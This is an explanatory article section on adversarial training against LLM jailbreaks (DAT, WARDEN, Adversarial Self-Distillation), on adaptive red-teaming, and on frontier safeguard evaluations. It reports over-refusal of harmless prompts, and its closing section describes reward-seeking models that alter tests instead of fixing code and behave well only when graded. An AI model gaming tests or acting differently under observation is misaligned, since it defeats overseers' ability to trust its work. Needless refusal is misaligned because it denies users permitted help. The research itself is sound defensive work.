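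The altered embeddings usually match no real words, so the search covers more inputs near each training prompt than an attacker could type. But it still starts from a fixed set of prompts. In tests on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, continuous adversarial training reduced the success rate of one attack, which makes many random changes to a request, from 99% to 0%. Fluent prompts written by a different kind of language model still succeeded for 88% of requests.

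### Generating the missing prompts

Hu and colleagues explain this weakness by splitting the error in adversarial training into two parts. Ideally, training would minimise

E over (x, y) from q of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ],

where q is the true distribution of prompts and harmful answers. In practice, a finite dataset replaces q, and an approximate search replaces the maximum. Continuous adversarial training improves the search, but it leaves the gaps in the dataset.

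Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model to fill the gaps. Most language models write from left to right and predict an answer from a prompt. A diffusion model can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can start from a harmful answer and generate prompts that might lead to it. This approach resembles the use of synthetic images to reduce robust overfitting.

For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts. They call the combination Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT).

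The table shows attack success rates on 100 other harmful requests to Llama3-8B. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of five attacks succeeds. The last column shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answers. MixAT is an earlier method that combines changes to words with changes to embeddings.

| Training | String search | Random alterations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
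|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

With DAT, at least one attack succeeded for 36% of requests, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. The model trained on generated prompts without the embedding search was still easy to break with random alterations, so the method needs both parts.

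Almost all of DAT's advantage comes from the column for prompts written by a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues used the same technique to write the training prompts, although for different requests. The results therefore show that DAT closes one large gap, but are weaker evidence about others. The five attacks in the main comparison do not include translating a request or rewriting it in the past tense, the failures that motivated the work.

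As the number of generated prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion-written attacks on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe prompts answered stayed at around 40%.

The choice of prompts mattered even more. The model resisted 78% of these attacks when the researchers trained it on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 candidates, but only 39% when they used the 16 least effective. It answered safe prompts at the same rate in both cases. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still better than training on the 16 least effective.

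Hu and colleagues also prove that the risk DAT minimises is within 2Mε of the true risk. Here M is the maximum absolute value of the loss, and ε is an upper bound on the average total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompt distribution and the true one. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2.

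The bound is hard to apply because nobody has the true distribution of harmful prompts to compare with. Keeping only the 16 most effective candidates also changes the distribution that the theorem describes. As in other adversarial training, the true risk is an average, so a rare failure hardly raises it.

### Reweighting the attacked prompts

Continuous adversarial training gives every attacked prompt the same weight, even if the model resists most of them easily. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add the exponential weights of a KL ball. Their method, WARDEN, first runs the usual search on each prompt to obtain a loss ℓᵢ, then minimises

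λε + (λ + κ) ln( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/(λ + κ)) ).

Here ε is the radius of the ball, κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and λ controls how unequal the weights are. If four attacked prompts have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the radius is 0.1, the worst prompt gets a weight of about 0.46 instead of 0.25.

The researchers tried two ways of setting λ. One recalculates the best value at every training step, and the other adjusts λ gradually along with the model's parameters. They added WARDEN to continuous adversarial training (CAT) and to CAPO, a version that needs no separate set of harmless conversations. The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack and the share of simple harmless requests that each model answered.

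| Model | Base method | How λ is set | Attack success, without → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | Recalculated | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | Recalculated | 10.00% → 5.75% | 100% → 95.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | Recalculated | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | Recalculated | 6.25% → 4.50% | 100% → 100% |
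| Llama-3-8B | CAT | Learned gradually | 6.25% → 0.00% | 100% → 65.0% |

Reweighting worked best with CAPO on Mistral-7B, where it more than halved the attack success rate with little downside. On Zephyr-7B it reduced the rate by a similar amount, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. The perfect score on Llama-3-8B also came with many unnecessary refusals. Judged by attack success rate alone, the last two models would have looked like clear improvements.

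The test sets were small, with 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. By the 3/n rule, an attack that fails on all 40 randomly chosen requests could still succeed on up to 7.5% of all such requests.

The strength of the reweighting needs careful tuning. On Mistral-7B, a radius of about 0.1 worked best. Larger values made the model easier to attack, probably because training concentrated on too few prompts. Fixing λ at 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, which is worse than without reweighting. Learning λ gradually from the same starting value gave 36.9%.

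Like every reweighting method, WARDEN cannot add prompts that are missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee robustness to attacks that differ substantially from those in training. DAT addresses that gap in coverage, so the two methods could in principle complement each other.

### Learning to turn back

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so it can still either refuse or comply after the first few words of a harmful answer. Adversarial training often teaches a fixed refusal, which mainly affects how an answer begins. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested later behaviour by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting each model continue. The DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B almost always refused when it wrote its own opening, but its direct refusals disappeared when eight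 tokens were supplied. It then mostly produced broken text and sometimes complied.

A simple calculation shows why ordinary tests can overlook this. Let p be the probability that a model starts to comply with a harmful request, and let r be the probability that it then turns back. If it refuses in all other cases, its total refusal rate is

(1 − p) + pr.

With p = 0.001, a model that never turns back refuses 99.9% of the time, and one that always turns back refuses 100% of the time. If an attack raises p to 0.9, the first model refuses only 10% of the time, while the second still refuses 100% of the time. Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved that training along a fixed set of answers can leave r completely undetermined if the model's behaviour at different points in its answers can vary independently. Real networks share parameters between these points, so some of the training may carry over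 from one point to another.

Their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the original request, which it usually refuses. At each position in the student's answer, training compares the probabilities p(v) that the student gives to each possible next token v with the teacher's probabilities q(v):

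Σ p(v) ln( p(v)/q(v) ).

Suppose that, under attack, the student has itself written the start of a harmful answer. It gives a probability of 0.8 to a token that continues the answer and 0.2 to one that turns away from it. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.36. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's probabilities at that point towards the teacher's.

The researchers also prove that the student's probability of turning back differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected sum of these losses over the rest of the answer. For K = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1. For K = 2 or more, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information. The bound is also useful only if the teacher turns back, and the actual training uses several approximations that weaken its link to the theorem.

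ASD trains only on answers that a judge model classifies as harmful, and adds a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts. After each round, the researchers generate new attacks against the updated model, trying about 228,000 prompts per round. The table compares the final models.

| Model | Training | Any attack succeeds | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
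| Qwen2.5-14B | No extra training | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | No extra training | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD made both models much harder to attack than DAT did. The models trained with ASD also turned back more often than those trained with DAT after every harmful opening the researchers supplied, although the gap shrank as the openings became longer. But ASD's training included every type of attack in the test, except that Qwen2.5-14B did not train on repeats of the unaltered request. DAT's training prompts came only from a diffusion model. The Go programs described earlier also resisted the attackers they had trained against, but lost to new ones.

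Over-refusal is clearest on Qwen2.5-14B, which answered fewer than a third of the safe prompts after ASD. It refused 68% of those with a harmless use of a word such as "kill", compared with 8% for the original model. In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. On Llama-3-8B, one round of ASD without the term for ordinary prompts made the model refuse every safe prompt. With that term, it still answered 75.6%.

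Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that, when Qwen2.5-14B was trained with DAT, 99.66% of its 100,000 answers to harmful requests were identical. The ASD model gave 99,981 different answers, which fits the idea that it learned to refuse in many ways instead of memorising a phrase.

The results for DAT are much worse here than in the original paper, which reported 18% for Qwen2.5-14B and 36% for Llama3-8B. Much of the difference comes from one attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. This attack succeeded for 35% and 38% of requests in the new tests, compared with 0% and 8% in the original paper. Results for the same defended models can therefore vary widely with how testers implement an attack and how many attempts they allow, so comparisons between methods are reliable only within a single set of tests.

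### Tests that adapt to the model

Most safety tests replay a fixed list of prompts. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) compares fixed tests with a search that learns from each result. One language model writes the tests, a second takes them, and a third judges the answers. After every test, the system selects which type of risk to try next.

To make this choice, the system keeps a count of the tests n and failures f for each type of risk. It draws a random number for each type from the distribution

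Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the type with the highest number. A type with 3 failures in 10 tests gets 0.33 on average. A type with no failures in 2 tests still gets 0.25, but one with no failures in 50 tests gets only 0.02. The search therefore returns to known weaknesses without abandoning areas it has hardly explored.

The researchers tested seven models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model with a fixed test for comparison failed more often under the adaptive search. The gap was largest for agents that use tools, which almost never failed on the fixed test.

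A search that concentrates on weak areas would have a higher failure rate even if it found nothing new. Suppose a model fails half of the tests in one category and none in another. Splitting the tests equally between them gives a failure rate of 25%, while drawing 90% of the tests from the first gives 45%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as failure rates in real use.

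However, this effect cannot explain all of the difference. One experiment tested Kimi K2.6 with every combination of seven test writers and seven judges. The fixed prompts gave failure rates of 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the adaptive searches gave 8.1% to 77%. Two of the judges found no failures on the fixed prompts, so repeating those prompts in different proportions would hardly have produced any, but the adaptive searches gave failure rates of 9% to 74% with the same two judges.

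The failure rate depended mostly on which model wrote the tests. GPT-5.5 found failures in 58% of its tests on average, while the other six test-writing models averaged between 13% and 26%. A model may therefore look safe only because its tester was weak. The failures also include false claims and unnecessary refusals, so these figures are not rates of harmful answers.

Adaptive tests are useful for training as well as evaluation. A fixed list of prompts becomes less informative once developers train on similar ones, but a search can look for remaining weaknesses. ASD regenerates its attacks after each round for this reason. The final test needs a different search, because the model may have learned to resist only the search used in training.

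### How far the results carry to frontier models

Researchers have tested DAT, WARDEN and ASD only on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading commercial models of 2026. Public evaluations show how well the safeguards of those commercial models hold up. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that runs its own tests. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse, and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

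| Model (November 2026) | Chemical: success per attempt | Biological: success per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of at least one success at a rate of 1.4%, and a 99.7% chance at a rate of 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder than others and attackers learn from their failures. The forecasting methods in an earlier section are meant to estimate from small tests how the risk grows with more attempts.

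A public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026 shows how much attackers differ. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models, and 2.8% of those messages got past a safeguard. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. An average rate therefore understates the risk from a skilled or persistent attacker.

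The contest supports the basic lesson of the small-model experiments that safeguards can stop most attacks and still leave failures that a thorough search can find. It does not show that DAT, WARDEN or ASD would work on a frontier model. A success rate per attempt cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other safeguards, such as input and output filters. It also does not measure refusals of harmless requests, which were the main drawback in the smaller experiments.

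### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Training on more varied situations can close a coverage gap, as it did for DAT. In reinforcement learning, however, variety may also encourage a more general kind of failure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some of a model's traits spread during training, with the aim of identifying the training pressures that make undesirable ones more common. Variety could be one of these pressures, because with the same amount of computation it may favour strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, which means doing whatever the model expects the grader to score highly.

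Suppose a model trains on 100,000 episodes in a single environment. A trick that works only in that environment and a general habit of pleasing the grader can both earn rewards in every episode. If developers instead spread the 100,000 episodes evenly over 100 environments, the trick can earn rewards in only 1,000 episodes, while the habit can still earn them in all 100,000.

Variety in training environments does not by itself favour reward-seeking over doing what the developer wants, because both work across environments. The two differ when the grader makes a mistake. For example, if a program checks only that a test passes, a reward-seeking model can alter the test instead of fixing the code, and training will reinforce this.

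A reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it expects to be graded, and differently when it doesn't. Adding more graded situations would not necessarily reveal this, because the model would behave well in those too. This behaviour would be close to a malign failure in Christiano's sense, since the model would remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

Apollo Research tested the framework in several reinforcement learning set-ups, but the effect of more varied training on the most advanced models is harder to establish. Gray Swan's cheating rates, which reach 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, show that agents sometimes take improper shortcuts, but not why. A model may cheat because it seeks reward in general or because it learned one particular trick, and more varied training should reduce only the second problem.
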